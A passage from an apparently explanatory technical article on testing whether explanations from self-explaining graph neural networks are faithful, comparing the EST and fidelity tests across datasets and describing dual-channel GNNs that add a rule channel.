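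EST's sampling is also very unlikely to include the explanation by itself, although the definition covers that case. Adding this case would take one extra run of the model and would make EST at least as strict as Fid−.

The opposite problem is a false alarm, where a faithful explanation is rejected. Each draw removes about half of the nodes outside the explanation, whereas Robust Fid− removes none. An edge between two nodes outside the explanation survives in only one draw in eight. A molecule that has lost most of its bonds is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they would rather reject some faithful explanations than approve an unfaithful one. But they checked for false alarms only on RBGV and the digits, so the rate on molecules is unknown.

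EST also cannot detect redundancy. An explanation that contains the whole graph leaves nothing to delete and always passes.

### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then applied EST to unmanipulated models, with settings chosen to favour small explanations. The table's middle columns show the percentage of explanations each test rejected. The last column describes typical explanations, in most cases from a single training run. DIR is a self-explaining GNN that keeps a fixed share of the nodes, here 10%.

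| Dataset and model | Accuracy | EST | Fid− | Robust Fid− | What the explanations contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 | One red or one blue node |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digit images, GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | The digit and some background |
| Digit images, SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 | Background |
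| Mutagenicity, GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | Common atoms such as carbon |
| Tweets, GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |
| Tweets, DIR | 82.5% | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | Punctuation and very common words |
| Tweets, SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 | Emotional words |

Label-signalling therefore arises without anyone intending it. In one run on RBGV, SMGNN selected the green and violet nodes for negative graphs and gave every node a score of zero for positive ones. An empty explanation is even smaller than a marker, and the theorem excludes it only by assumption. For the negative graphs in that run, EST rejected 99% of the explanations and Fid− rejected none.

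In the digit-image dataset, each graph represents a handwritten digit, with small patches of the image as nodes. EST rejected 2.4% of GSAT's explanations, which mostly covered the digit, and 99.5% of SMGNN's, which covered the background. GSAT also scored higher on plausibility, with 82.5 to SMGNN's 43.2, where 50 is chance.

This comparison of the two designs is confounded, however. GSAT kept its usual settings, while SMGNN's size penalty was 100 times as large as in another experiment in the same paper, where its accuracy was 89.9%. SMGNN's scores on the digits were also sometimes so low that no node reached the 0.5 threshold, and Azzolin and colleagues then rescaled them to obtain an explanation. A model that classifies most digits correctly with such low scores may well be using the soft-weight leak.

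GSAT's 0% on tweets comes from selecting every word, so it is no better as an explanation than SMGNN's 99.5%. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, attribute redundant explanations that also vary between training runs to weak size limits. Too strong a limit is also harmful. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* reports that increasing SMGNN's size penalty on BA-2Motifs eventually reduced accuracy from about 96% to 81% and made even the scores of motif edges depend on the weights of the edges around them. Users have to find a setting between these extremes without knowing the correct explanation.

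The Mutagenicity results are the hardest to interpret. Individual carbon atoms are a poor explanation of mutagenicity, which supports the high rejection rate, but some of those rejections may be false alarms caused by broken molecules.

### Rules instead of subgraphs

On RBGV, even a faithful subgraph is a poor explanation. Suppose a graph has 30 blue nodes and 25 red ones. To guarantee a positive prediction whatever happens to the rest of the graph, an explanation needs 26 blue nodes, enough to outnumber all the red ones. There are 27,405 ways to choose them, and none of these explanations includes a red node, although the label depends on both colours. The short rule "more blue than red" fully explains the label and applies to every graph.

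The smallest subgraph with the same label as the full graph is shorter but leaves out too much. In their 2025 paper on self-explaining GNNs, Azzolin and colleagues compare the rules "the graph has at least one edge" and "every node has at least one edge". For any graph that satisfies both, the smallest explanation under either rule is a single edge, so a reader cannot tell from the explanation which rule the model follows.

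They propose a dual-channel GNN, which adds a simple rule to a self-explaining GNN:

f(G) = aggr(g₁(G), g₂(G)).

The first channel, g₁, is an ordinary self-explaining GNN that selects a subgraph. The second, g₂, sums the features of all nodes and applies a linear model to the totals. If the features record each node's colour, a weight of +1 for blue and −1 for red gives the counting rule. The function aggr is a small network that learns how much to use each channel, and all three parts train together.

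Azzolin and colleagues tested whether the model picks the right channel by switching each one off after training. These are the accuracies with GSAT as the first channel:

| What determines the label | Channel used | Both channels | Rule only | Subgraph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether red or blue is more common | Rule | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| At least two red nodes and a cycle | Both | 100% | 50% | 60% |
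| A planted motif | Subgraph | 93% | 34% | 93% |

In the middle task, the model uses a rule to check for two red nodes, so the subgraph shows only the cycle.

Rules also worked better on some unfamiliar graphs. Adding a rule channel to SMGNN raised its accuracy from 85% to 100% on one shifted version of the counting task, but lowered it from 62% to 43% on one shifted version of the motif task.

On real data, the rule channel made little difference to accuracy, but it sometimes revealed what the task required. On the AIDS dataset of molecules, most versions of the model relied on the rule channel, and a further experiment showed that a rule about the number of atoms was enough for a perfect score. A reader could hardly have learned from a highlighted group of atoms that the model was responding to the molecule's size.

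The rule channel works only when the reader can interpret the node features and the label depends on their totals. It could not express a condition such as "this node has more red neighbours than blue ones". The subgraph channel is still a self-explaining GNN, with the same leaks and the same freedom to signal a label, so its explanations need as much testing as before. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno et al., 2025) goes further with LogiX-GIN, which builds logic layers into the GNN so that the model produces its rules as it learns the task.
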